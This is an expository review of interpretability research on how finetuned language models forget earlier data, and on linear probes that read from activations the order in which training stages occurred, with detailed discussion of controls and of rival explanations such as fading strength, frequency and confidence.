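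2. They fitted a linear probe that read a hidden symbol from the activations, using only sequences with kept rules, and tested it on sequences where that symbol had turned into a deleted pair. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented the deleted pair like its synonyms. Accuracy stayed close to 100% long after the model had stopped writing such pairs.
3. They measured how well the model predicted the last token when the earlier text contained deleted rules but the right continuation did not. This ability also stayed intact at first, and it began to decline at about the same time as the activations changed.

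The second and third quantities took orders of magnitude more steps to decline than the first. In between, the model could still interpret deleted rules but no longer used them to generate sequences. When Luo and colleagues prompted it with the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it usually identified the hidden symbol correctly but continued the sequence with kept rules.

#### Why the learning rate affects the two differently

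Luo and colleagues propose that a consistent push in one direction causes the fast change, while accumulated noise causes the slow one. They used the Adam optimizer, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If all the steps go the same way, a weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, most of them cancel, and it travels only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore

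consistent push: t ≈ d/η,

random steps: t ≈ (d/η)².

At a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 steps if they all go in the same direction and about 10,000 if their directions are random. At a tenth of that learning rate, it takes about 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps, respectively.

No batch of finetuning data contains the deleted rules, so every batch trains the model to stop producing them. But the data also contain no examples that would preserve or damage the internal representation of those rules. According to this hypothesis, the average gradient doesn't change that representation, but random differences between batches gradually degrade it.

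The researchers tested the prediction at three learning rates (η), from 0.00003 to 0.0003. When they multiplied the number of steps by η, the curves for the model's output coincided, while the curves for its activations coincided when they multiplied by η² instead. Swapping the two scalings made the curves separate. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as expected if the weights were moving randomly.

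The slow loss doesn't depend on continued suppression of the deleted rules. Ordinary training keeps making these rules less probable even when they are already very rare, which might damage the representations. Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the training loss to ignore any wrong token whose probability was already less than about 1/3,000 of the most probable token's. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer, but the activations deteriorated on the same schedule as before. The main evidence that noise causes the slow loss is its scaling with η², since any other consistent push should follow 1/η.

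The slow loss of representations also depended on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so moves the weights from their pretrained values towards zero. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, this takes about 1/(ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.1, that is about 100,000 steps, far longer than many finetuning runs. When weight decay acted faster than the noise that otherwise erased the representations, they disappeared sooner. A weak pull towards the pretrained weights delayed the loss, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run. Neither weight decay nor this pull changed how quickly the model stopped producing deleted rules.

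The results for relearning speed were slightly different. After the fast change but before the slow one, a model retrained on the full grammar recovered the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them. After the slow change, this was true only at the top level. Relearning had already begun to take longer while the probe's accuracy was still near 100%, because the rules had become so improbable that the model needed more steps to undo the suppression. This test used only one random seed.

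#### Natural language and code

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model pretrained on English and French and then finetuned only on English. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To test whether it still processed the meaning of French text, they compared its activations for normal French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets became more alike only after about 100 steps, a sign that the activations were reflecting less of the sentences' meaning.

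A model retrained on both languages from step 100 recovered its French almost at once. When retraining started at step 1,000 or later, the model took nearly as long to recover its French as a model that had only learned English took to learn it. Experiments with English and Turkish gave similar results, so the effect doesn't seem to require closely related languages.

In this case the second change also came early. A hundred steps covered only about 3.3 million tokens, fewer than many finetuning runs use. However, the model was very small, and each finetuning condition used one random seed. The experiments that varied the learning rate all used the artificial grammar.

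The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python code with only one style of indentation or one way of formatting text. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases".

In all these experiments, the finetuning data covered only part of what the model already knew, whereas a typical sequence of stages also adds new material. When the researchers replaced the rules at one level of the grammar with new ones, the model first stopped relying on the affected structure and then relearned it. They couldn't tell from their measurements whether the old representations had survived. We therefore can't infer from these results how long facts from D1 would last while a model learns D2 to D6.

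*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) comes closer to that case because it studies what happens to old facts as a model learns new ones. It also finds two processes. All the old facts quickly become harder to access, by an amount that depends on what the new data have in common, and each fact also erodes separately and more slowly. This would fit the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose model stopped answering questions about invented people within 150 steps but kept nearly all the facts. The evidence comes from a deliberately extreme minimal model and one pretrained model.

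### Recovery before re-exposure

Performance on old material can also improve before the model trains on it again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, finetuned the language model Pythia 1B on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten gradient steps on each. They went through the articles five times in the same order and tested the model on all of them throughout.

On the second pass, loss on the first article rose as usual while the model trained on the next ones, but it peaked around article 60 and then fell. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten since last training on it. The other articles showed the same pattern, which Yang and colleagues call anticipatory recovery. When they shuffled the order on each pass, keeping only the first article in place, loss on that article rose until the model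 trained on it again.

They measure the effect with a recovery score:

recovery = (peak loss − loss just before retraining) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous training).

For example, if the loss on an article is 1.0 right after the model trains on it, peaks at 2.0, and falls to 1.4 before the model trains on it again, recovery is 0.6/1.0 = 60%.

Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 and 410 million parameters. Models that started from random weights also showed the effect, though less strongly, so it does not depend on pretraining. The effect grew with more gradient steps per article and shrank when the researchers froze more of the early layers or used longer excerpts. It seems to require that the model fit each article well before training moves to the next. Yang and colleagues found it with as few as 10 and as many as 200 articles, and also in several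 image models.

No input contained more than one article, so the model couldn't have learned from the text which article came next. Training seems to make the model's internal representations of neighbouring articles more alike, so that training on one also improves performance on the other. In one check, training on an article lowered the loss on the article before it nearly as much as on the one after it, which suggests similarity more than prediction of the next article.

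A toy model shows how this similarity could arise. Each article i has a fixed vector xᵢ, and a slowly changing matrix P turns it into a representation Pxᵢ. A second set of weights, w, changes quickly. In the simplest version, the loss is half the squared distance between Pxᵢ and w. When training reaches article i, w still equals the representation of article i − 1. If xᵢ has length one, a gradient step of size α on P gives

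new Pxᵢ = (1 − α) Pxᵢ + α w.

With α = 0.1, the article's representation moves a tenth of the way towards its predecessor's. Training then sets w to the new Pxᵢ and continues with the next article. After many passes, neighbours have similar representations. Because the sequence repeats, the last article is a neighbour of the first, so training near the end of a pass brings w closer to the value that fits the first article.

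This repeated averaging might also arrange the articles in a circle, because it quickly removes sharp differences between neighbours, while a single gradual change around the whole sequence lasts much longer. In Pythia 1B, the output layer's weights, plotted along their three main directions of change, traced a spiral that made one turn per pass and gradually converged. Just before the model returned to an article, its weights were approaching where they had been when it last trained on that article. In a 410-million-parameter model, the activations for the first article also changed less on each successive pass.

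Anticipatory recovery requires a repeating sequence that the model has already gone through at least once. A model that goes through D1 to D6 once has never trained on D1 after D6, so this effect gives no reason to expect its performance on D1 to recover towards the end. The experiment tested the model on the same articles it had trained on, so it measured memory for particular texts rather than a general skill. Yang and colleagues could not explain why the effect was stronger in language models than in other networks.

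## Reading the order of stages from activations

Yang and colleagues studied a repeating sequence, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model's activations show the order of training stages after a single pass. They trained a model on information about six groups of people, one group after another, then checked whether its activations for each person's name revealed that person's group. An early workshop paper, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency* (2025), focused on two groups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues published the six-stage version at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2026, with the same main results as their 2025 preprint.

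### Names with no history

The researchers took 16,000 people from a database of famous historical figures and prepared questions about six attributes: gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. The answers are short and coarse, such as "19 century", "Europe" or "actor". The model trained on four of the six questions for each person, or 64,000 question-answer pairs.

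In all of them, a random alias such as "sjdhf" replaced the person's real name. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, would have been pretrained on much more text about Cleopatra than about a minor painter. With real names, its activations would reflect that difference, and a probe might detect how famous people are instead of when finetuning covered them. A random alias has no such history, and its letters don't indicate the stage.

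The six datasets contain the same kinds of questions about different people, with about 2,600 names in each. The model trained on the datasets in turn, for five epochs (complete passes through the data) each. With 128 examples per step, a stage takes about 420 steps, so by the end of D6 the model had gone about 2,100 steps without training on a name from D1. The optimizer restarted at every stage. The learning rate stayed constant, so a falling learning rate can't be the explanation here for a close fit to the latest dataset, though Yu and colleagues suggested that it helps explain why models fit that dataset so closely.

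The test questions took four forms, including "What does sjdhf mean?" and "Who is sjdhf?", none of which appeared in training. Each experiment used only one form, and the prompts stopped just before the answer. Test questions in the same experiment therefore differed only in the name, and any difference between their activations had to come from the name and what the model had learned about it.

Every alias also had the same number of tokens, three for the random strings. In the "What does sjdhf mean?" version, the prompt has 15 tokens and the alias is always in the same place, so the researchers could average the activations at the end of the alias, or at the end of the prompt, over thousands of aliases. With aliases of different lengths, the same position would have fallen inside some aliases and after others, and the averages would have mixed different parts of the question. The activations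 before the alias are identical for every person.

### Building the direction

For a given run, test question, layer and token position, let c₁ to c₆ be the centroids of the six datasets. The main results use the last prompt token at layer 13 of 16. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plotted four finetuning runs, each with its own aliases and test question. Two runs used random strings as aliases. The other two used phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and had much more varied training sentences.

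To find the training-order direction, they took one run of each kind and computed c₁ − c₆ for all four test questions. This gave eight vectors, which they averaged:

v = (1/8) Σ (c₁ − c₆).

In all four runs, the centroids of D1 to D6 lie along v in the order of training. The gaps between recent stages are larger than those between old ones.

Part of this result is built into the method. In the two runs that supplied v, D1 and D6 would land at opposite ends even if the activations held no trace of the training order, because v is the difference between their averages. The other four centroids would then bunch near the middle and match the training order by chance only 1 time in 24. The two runs that did not contribute to v provide cleaner evidence. In both, the six centroids ran in order from D1 to D6, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 720 in each run.

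The choice of D1 and D6 isn't essential either. The researchers also built axes from other pairs of centroids, and nearly all of them gave the same picture:

| Centroids used for the axis | Order of the six centroids |
|---|---|
| D1 and D6 | Correct |
| D2 and D5 | Correct |
| D3 and D5 | Correct |
| D3 and D4 | Correct |
| D5 and D6 | Correct |
| D1 and D2 | A few neighbours swapped in several runs |
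| D2 and D3 | A few neighbours swapped in several runs |

The two exceptions use adjacent stages from early in the sequence, whose centroids are very close together, so chance differences between the names have a large effect on the axis. If two centroids lie 0.1 apart along the true direction and chance adds a difference of 0.2 at right angles to it, the axis will be off by 63 degrees. With a true gap of 2.7 and the same chance difference, it will be off by only 4 degrees.

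The D5–D6 result is more surprising, because that axis puts D1 to D4 in the right order without using any activations for names from those four datasets. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a direction found this way might even reveal something about the order of pretraining data.

### How parallel the lines are

In the plot, each run's six centroids form a nearly straight line, and the four lines are roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, because they would expect a direction created by finetuning to differ from run to run. This argument isn't conclusive, since the runs started from the same weights and trained on the same kinds of facts, so finetuning could have created similar directions in all of them. The researchers suspect that models trained from scratch on different data would not share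 a direction, but they did not test this.

The lines also look more alike in the plot than the directions are in the full activation space. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers trained probes on activations from the ninth layer to tell D1 from D6 in two runs with different aliases and test questions. At the last token, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53, an angle of about 58 degrees. At other matching tokens, the values were between 0.35 and 0.46.

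This is still far more agreement than chance would produce. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, and the similarities fell to about zero when the researchers trained one run's probes on random labels. The probe directions from the two runs therefore overlap, but much of each direction is not shared. Some of the unshared part is probably noise, since a probe trained on a few thousand names also fits accidental patterns in them.

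### A straight line only in projection

The centroids lie on a straight line only in certain projections. For example, the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0) form a straight line if we plot only their first two coordinates, but in three dimensions the middle point is off the line through the other two.

The axes of the main plot make such a bend hard to see. The horizontal axis is v. For the vertical axis, the researchers removed each centroid's component along v and took the first principal component of what was left, the direction in which the remaining points vary most. They computed it from the centroids of all four runs together, so it probably reflects differences between runs more than any curve within one run. They chose it partly because it keeps the four lines apart.

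In a principal component analysis of a single set of six centroids, the first component accounted for 72% of the variance and the second for 10.4%. In the plane of these two components, the centroids follow a slight curve in the order of training. The other 18% or so of the variance lies outside that plane. A single direction is therefore enough to recover the order, but it doesn't capture all the differences between the centroids.

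The same plane holds only 1.13% of the total variance of the activations. That is more than the 0.1% or so that an average plane in 2,048 dimensions would hold, but most of the variation between names is unrelated to the order of training. In a run with two stages, the largest component held nearly 7% of the variance, and the names from the two stages overlapped completely along it, so anyone who looked only at the largest components would miss the trace.

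A direction can hold very little of the variance and still separate two groups well, because accuracy depends on the gap between the groups relative to their spread in that direction. Suppose two equally large groups each have a standard deviation of s in all 2,048 directions, and their centres are 2.56s apart along one of them. A probe would reach 90% accuracy. The variance along that direction would be s² + (1.28s)² = 2.64s², compared with s² for each of the others, so that direction would hold about 0.13% of the total.

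### Telling individual names apart

The order of the centroids shows only that the stages differ on average. To measure how well the stage can be identified from a single name, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe for each of the fifteen pairs of stages and tested it on held-out names. Each probe learned its own direction and was not restricted to v. The direction learned for D1 and D6 seems to separate those stages better than the difference of means does.

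The table shows the accuracy of each probe after all six stages, at layer 13 and the last token of the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 52% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 91% |
| D2 | | 53% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| D3 | | | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| D4 | | | | 62% | 78% |
| D5 | | | | | 62% |

Accuracy rises with the distance between the stages, and for a given distance it is usually higher for recent ones. For names learned three stages apart, accuracy is 71% for D1 and D4, 80% for D2 and D5, and 85% for D3 and D6. A probe can barely distinguish D1 from D2. The trace therefore indicates only roughly how long ago a name was learned, with less separation between the oldest stages.

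The figures for adjacent stages probably understate the distance between them. Under the bell-curve assumption, 91% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 spreads between D1 and D6. The five gaps between adjacent stages should add up to about the same, but the table implies a total of only 1.7. A likely reason is that each probe was trained on only about 4,300 names in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so when the real difference is small, the probe picks up a lot of noise and misses part of the signal.

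The directions of the probes support this explanation. The D1–D6 and D2–D5 probes had a cosine similarity of 0.75, although they had no training names in common. The similarity was only 0.07 between the D1–D2 and D5–D6 probes, each of which had to separate neighbouring stages. It was −0.31 between the D1–D2 and D2–D3 probes. Both were trained on the D2 names, which count as late for the first probe and early for the second, so an accidental pattern in those names pushes the two probes in opposite directions.

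The distance between two stages also depends on how long the stages are. *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency* reports 90% accuracy for the two consecutive datasets in the two-stage experiments, but only 62% for D5 and D6, which are also consecutive. The two-stage datasets have 8,000 names each, so a stage lasts about 1,250 steps, three times as long as in the six-stage sequence. Datasets three stages apart in that sequence are also separated by about 1,250 steps, and the accuracies for them are 71% to 85%. The two-stage probes also had three times as many names to learn from, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

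#### Layers and tokens

The researchers trained separate D1–D6 probes for every layer and token position. Accuracy can't be better than chance before the name begins. It also stayed at chance for the first tokens of the name, which makes sense because many names can begin with the same token. The model has to combine all three tokens of "sjdhf" to identify it.

Accuracy was highest at the end of the name and at the last token of the prompt, in the second half of the network (layers 8 to 16). Marks and Tegmark's experiments on true and false statements pointed to similar places. In an online summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 95% for distinguishing early from late names, compared with 91% in the table.

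### Ruling out differences between the datasets

A probe that separates D1 from D6 could in principle detect something other than training order. Its accuracy fell to 50% with shuffled labels and on the model before finetuning, but a difference between the datasets might become detectable only after finetuning.

A third control by Krasheninnikov and colleagues rules out the possibility that the probe was detecting chance differences in the datasets' content. They trained a model on all six datasets shuffled together from the start, and accuracy was again 50%. Suppose D6 happened to include more musicians than D1. A probe on the pretrained model's activations would find nothing, because that model had no information that "sjdhf" was a musician. After finetuning, the activations would encode occupation, and a probe could use it to guess the stage. But a probe should then also succeed on the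 model trained on the shuffled data, which included the same people. It did not, so the difference must come from the separation into stages.

None of this shows which consequence of staged training the probes detect. They might, for instance, detect only that the model is more confident about names it was trained on recently. The researchers tested several such explanations, and also trained the model again on old datasets and on all six mixed together, to find out what the direction responds to.

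### Other models, data and training methods

The effect does not depend on one model or one style of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment under several conditions:

| What they changed | Result for D1 against D6 |
|---|---|
| Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters | The core findings held |
| LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B instead of full finetuning on Llama 3.2 1B | About 85% |
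| Natural-sounding aliases and varied sentences | About 80% |
| The same, with one epoch per stage and five times as many examples per name | No different from the five-epoch version |

The natural-style data were much more varied than the original questions. The researchers built each alias from one or two adjectives and a noun, and combined 175 sentence templates with 98 ways of introducing the name, which gave 17,150 forms. One template reads "The records show ENTITY's birth in ANSWER". Accuracy was about ten percentage points lower than with the random strings. Since the aliases and the sentences changed together, it's impossible to tell which change made the stages harder to separate.

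The LoRA result has the same problem, because the 8B model that scored lower than the 1B model differed from it in both size and training method. The run still showed that the trace appears under LoRA, in this case with a single adapter of rank 128. That rank is fairly high, so the adapter had many parameters to change.

The single-epoch version tests whether the trace depends on repeating the same examples. In the standard setup, the model trained five times on each of the four examples about a person. In this version, it trained once on each of twenty different examples, so the total amount of text stayed the same. The trace evidently doesn't require repeated examples. However, the name still appeared twenty times within its stage, so the result doesn't show that a single mention would leave a readable trace.

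### Dating a single question

In the main experiment, the model learned everything about a person in one stage. The name "sjdhf" and a fact about "sjdhf" were therefore equally recent, and the probe could have used either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated the two in another experiment with two stages, where every person appeared in both stages but with different questions in each. For example, in the first stage the model might learn when "sjdhf" was born, and in the second what "sjdhf" did, with the order reversed for someone else.

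They then tested the probes on the questions the model had trained on, instead of on a new form of question. For example, a probe had to classify "When was sjdhf born?" as coming from the first stage or the second. It was right only about 60% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumption, this means the two groups were about half a standard deviation apart, a fifth of the gap that would give 90% accuracy. After further training on both datasets mixed together, this weaker trace disappeared, but the trace for whole names was still detectable.

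The activations therefore carry much more information about when the model learned about a person than about when it learned a particular fact. Such a probe would have the best chance of finding recent edits to a model if they added a batch of facts about people the model had never encountered. The experiment gives little reason to expect that the probe would find one changed fact about someone who appears throughout the training data.

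The preprint does not report how many questions about D1 the model could still answer after D6, so we also can't tell whether the names with a weaker trace are the ones whose facts the model has forgotten.

### A model that names the stage

To test whether the model itself can use this information, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had already been through two stages and finetuned it on a new kind of question, which stage an alias came from. The correct answer was "A" for the first stage and "B" for the second. After training on 80% of the aliases, about 12,800, the model answered correctly for 79.8% of the other 3,200.

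The test names did not appear in this last round of finetuning, so the model could not have memorised their labels. It must have learned a general rule that connects some property of its own processing to the right letter. The model's later computations can therefore use this information to determine its output. The finetuned model was still about ten points less accurate than the two-stage probes, so it did not use all the information that a linear classifier could read.

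This result is weaker than it may sound, because the model learned to give these answers from thousands of labelled examples. The finetuned model therefore resembles a probe, the main difference being that the classifier consists of the model's own weights and outputs its answer as a token. The experiment doesn't show that the model before this finetuning could have named the stage or tended to keep track of its training history.

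It also doesn't show that the model uses the direction when answering ordinary questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to use the trace without being taught to if that lowered its training loss. One way to test whether the model uses the direction would be to move the activations for a D1 name along v until they resembled those for a D6 name, then check whether the model answered differently about that person. The test would also need to move the activations equally far in random directions, to check whether general damage could explain any change in the answers. The preprint reports no experiment of this kind.

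## What the training-order direction responds to

After a single pass through D1 to D6, the D6 names are the last to have entered training and the most recently trained on, and the model is probably also most confident about them. The training-order direction v could reflect order of entry, recency or confidence, because all three put the stages in the same order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated some of these by changing the training sequence and projecting the new centroids onto v.

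### Repeating a stage and lengthening a stage

In one set of runs, the model completed all six stages and then trained again on one of the earlier datasets as a seventh stage. The centroid of that dataset moved to the recent end of v. The direction v therefore can't reflect when the model first saw each dataset, because retraining doesn't change that.

The centroids of the datasets that had followed the repeated one sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed. After a second round of D4, for example, D5 could end up nearer the recent end than D6, although the model had trained on D6 more recently. Time since last exposure doesn't explain this reversal. A possible reason comes from the toy model of Yang and colleagues, in which each item's representation moves towards that of the item before it. D5 would then resemble D4 more than D6 does, and new training on D4 would affect D5 more.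 Nobody has tested whether this happens here.

In another set of runs, one stage lasted 15 epochs instead of five. Its centroid moved further towards the recent end, so the amount of training matters as well as its timing. The longer stage also added about 830 steps between the earlier stages and the end of training, which could by itself widen the gap between its centroid and theirs. But the added steps can't explain why the longer stage's own centroid moved, because the same number of steps followed that stage as before. All six centroids stayed in training order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a much larger difference, such as a stage of 30 epochs followed by one of three, would reverse the order.

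These results fit a simple picture in which training on a name builds up some kind of strength, which then fades while the model trains on other names. Suppose the strength is 1 at the end of a name's own stage and falls by 40% in every later stage. After D6, the strengths would be

| D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |

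The gaps are wider between recent stages than between earlier ones, as they are along v. Repeating a stage would restore its strength, and making the stage longer would increase it further.

The picture also implies that names from early stages should look almost like untrained names, and along v they do. In projections of the checkpoints from after each stage, the untrained datasets lay at one end of v and the latest dataset at the other. From the fourth stage onwards, D1 was indistinguishable along v from datasets that the model had yet to train on. But another axis always clearly separated trained and untrained names, so the activations preserve a difference between old names and untrained ones that v doesn't capture.

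### Thirty epochs of mixed training

The researchers then trained the six-stage model for 30 more epochs on all the datasets shuffled together, which took about 15,000 steps, six times as many as the original sequence. During this training, every name appeared equally often and, on average, equally recently. After the last epoch, the six centroids were closer together but still in their original order, which fading strength can't explain.

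Probe accuracy for D1 against D6 fell from over 90% to about 63%, and from about 80% to about 60% with the natural-sounding aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained new probes at every checkpoint, so outdated probes don't explain the decline. Most of the decline happened in the first few epochs, and accuracy barely changed after that.

If v reflected only time since last exposure, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. We would expect the same if v reflected fading strength, because both groups gain equally from mixed training while the old difference between them shrinks. The mixed training lasted as long as 36 of the original stages, so even if the difference shrank by only 10% per stage, about 2% of it would remain by the end.

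The researchers suggest that the average time of all exposures might be a better interpretation, but they doubt that it fits the flat accuracy curves. A rough calculation supports their doubt. D1's training was centred on step 208 and D6's on step 2,292, a gap of about 2,080 steps. After k mixed epochs, each name has been through five early passes and k later ones, so the gap between the averages is

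2,080 × 5 / (5 + k).

The remaining gap is a third of the original after 10 mixed epochs and a seventh after 30. The observed probe accuracy curves were nearly level between those two points. Accuracy would have fallen from about 67% to about 58% if the distance between the two groups of activations had shrunk in proportion to the gap.

The re-exposure runs are even clearer evidence against this interpretation. When the model is trained on D1 again as a seventh stage, D1's average exposure time is step 1,458, the same as D4's. If the interpretation were right, D1's centroid would have landed beside D4's, but it moved to the recent end.

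| What v might reflect | Would a repeated dataset move to the recent end? | Would a longer stage move its own centroid forward? | Would the order survive mixed training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of first exposure | No | No | Yes |
| Time since last exposure | Yes | No | No |
| Average time of all exposures | No | No | Yes, but ever more weakly |
| Strength that builds up and fades | Yes | Yes | No |
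| **Observed** | Yes | Yes | Yes, weakly but steadily |

None of the four explanations fits all the results. A combination might, if most of the difference between stages fades but a small part persists. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that this part persists because gradient descent creates no pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the training objective.

Much smaller networks provide a clearer example of this. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) studies recurrent networks whose connections come from a few vectors. The dot products between these vectors, called overlaps, describe the network. Some overlaps affect the network's output and therefore the loss, while others, called "loss-invisible", do not. The study started from identical twin networks, trained one on task A and the other on task B, and then trained both on task C. A classifier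 then had to identify a network's first task from its overlaps.

Without noise, both kinds of overlap seemed to reveal the training order. After the researchers added a little noise, the overlaps that affect the loss predicted which task came first no better than chance, but the loss-invisible overlaps still revealed it. Training on C had pushed the overlaps that affect the loss towards the same values in both twins, while the loss-invisible ones could stay different. In linear networks with a vanishingly small learning rate, however, the loss-invisible overlaps return to their original values, so they can't store the history.

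The parallel with language models is only suggestive, because nobody has shown that the surviving part of the training-order trace has no effect on the loss. If it has none, that would explain why the trace survives in language models but not in the linear models discussed earlier, where joint training from zero weights leads to a single solution and erases the order. A large neural network can usually fit the same data equally well with many different weights, and its final weights can depend on its starting weights.

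Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned off weight decay, which shrinks weights whether or not they affect the loss and so could remove such leftovers. Ordinary weight decay would probably not have erased the trace over the 15,000 steps, at least not by shrinkage alone. At their learning rate of 0.00005, a common decay coefficient of 0.1 would have shrunk a weight by only about 7%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

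The idea that names differ in strength resembles an earlier finding about familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found directions in activations that distinguish entities a model can recall facts about from ones it can't. By changing activations along these directions, they could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about well-known entities or invent details about unknown ones. In their online summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the earlier finding concerns whether something appeared in a model's training data, while theirs concerns when it appeared.

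They tested the connection by building a "seen against never seen" axis from their own names. At each checkpoint before the sixth stage, when the model had trained on D1 but not D6, they took the difference between the D1 and D6 centroids, then averaged these differences. This determines the positions of D1 and the untrained names, but it uses no activations for D2 to D5 and gives no reason to expect D6 to move to the recent end once the model trains on it. All the trained datasets still lined up along this axis in training order.

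This result has at least three possible interpretations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the ability to tell known from unknown entities could be a by-product of a richer record of when the model learned things, or that this ability and the training-order direction could both reflect the model's confidence. The third interpretation is that models represent degrees of familiarity, and training order shows up because older names have become less familiar. This requires no record of time, and it fits the effect of longer stages. But it does not easily explain the result of mixed training, after which the model had made 35 passes over every dataset and should have been about equally familiar with all the names.

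It's also unclear how close the axis built from invented names is to the directions that Ferrando and colleagues found. The axis and those directions come from different methods and different entities, and the 2025 preprint doesn't measure the angle between them. A good test would be to find a familiarity direction in the pretrained model using famous and obscure real people, then project the invented names onto it after six stages of finetuning. If the names fell in the order of training, that would be strong evidence that familiarity and training order share a direction.

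### How often, as opposed to when

A model's internal representations also reflect how often something appeared in its training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a country, "has the capital" and a city. A relation has a linear representation in their sense if a linear map can turn the model's representation of the subject into that of the right object. They found that such maps consistently formed once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together at least 1,000 times in OLMo 7B's pretraining data, or 2,000 times in GPT-J's, though some formed at lower counts.

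The timing of those appearances in pretraining made no difference, which suggests that frequency affects a model separately from training order. Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression model to predict how often a term had appeared, using measurements of how good the linear representations were. Its error stayed low on a different language model with different pretraining data. The regression combines several such measurements, so this isn't evidence that frequency lies along one direction the way training order does.

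Frequency can't explain the order of the six stages, because every name in them appeared 20 times. But frequency may help explain why a stage of 15 epochs, with 60 appearances per name, moved further along v. Real names differ enormously in frequency, so it would be much harder to separate how often a model trained on a name from how recently.

### Confidence as an explanation

Perhaps v reflects the model's confidence in its predictions. A model should predict text better if it was trained on that text recently, and its activations might encode how accurate its predictions are. The probes would then detect training order only because it affects prediction.

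Jacob Drori tested the second half of this argument in *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, using Llama 3.2 1B, the model from the main experiments. Drori used least squares to fit a linear map that predicts, from the activation at a token, the score (logit) the model had given that token when predicting it from the preceding text.

In the second half of the network, except for the last layer, the map accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the logit (R² above 0.6). These are roughly the layers where the training-order probes work best. Drori suggested that this relationship might explain the trace if more recent data have lower loss.

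For example, suppose the tokenizer splits "sjdhf" into "sj", "dh" and "f". A model that was just finetuned on this name might assign "dh" a high probability after "sj". The activation at "dh" would then reflect a successful prediction, and activations at later tokens could carry this information too. If the model had last seen the name five stages earlier, it would assign "dh" a lower probability.

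Drori's experiment doesn't show that this happens. Common tokens tend to get higher logits than rare ones whatever the context, and an activation contains plenty of information about which token the model has just read. Some of the 60% may therefore come from recognising the token rather than representing the prediction's accuracy. Predicting the logit's deviation from that token's usual value would be a better test. The explanation also depends on a difference in loss between old and recent names, and the 2025 preprint doesn't report the loss for each dataset.

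Mixed training is a problem for this explanation too, because 30 epochs of it should have made the model about equally confident about all six datasets. But 63% accuracy requires a gap of only 0.66 spreads, and a small remaining difference in confidence might be enough to produce that.

### Matching the two groups

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to rule out confidence and other simple explanations in a model finetuned in two stages. They began with the length, or norm, of the activation vectors.

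| Token | Mean norm, first stage | Mean norm, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that closes the name | 24.09 | 23.88 |
| Question mark | 11.31 | 11.31 |
| Last token of the prompt | 15.43 | 16.14 |

At the last token, activations for second-stage names had norms about 4.5% larger, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. If the norms are normally distributed, a classifier that used only the norm would be right about 62% of the time, far less often than the probes. At the end of the name, second-stage names had the smaller norms. At the question mark, the mean norms did not differ, but probes were still right about 70% of the time. The researchers describe the distributions there as identical, although the test they report compares only the means. Even so, it's hard to see how norms could explain the probes' success at that token.

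Other statistics might still matter, alone or in combination, so they matched the two groups on 13 of them. Six describe the activation vector. These are its norm, its largest entry, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its entries. (Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are.) The other seven describe the logits and serve as measures of confidence. These are the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the logits, the largest logit, the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and the logsumexp (the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials).

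The matching worked as follows:

1. Divide the range of each statistic into N bins. Six statistics with 15 bins each make 15⁶, or about 11 million, possible combinations.
2. Sort the names used to train the probe into these combinations, and discard any combination that doesn't contain names from both stages.
3. Keep equal numbers from each stage. If a combination contains seven first-stage names and three second-stage names, keep three of each.
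4. Train a new probe on the names that are left, and another on a random selection of the same size.

The random selection is necessary because a probe gets worse with less data, whichever names are discarded. If the trace came from the matched statistics, the probe trained on matched names should do much worse than the one trained on random names. The researchers tried between 5 and 75 bins per statistic. They matched the activation statistics and the logit statistics in separate experiments, so they never controlled all 13 statistics at once.

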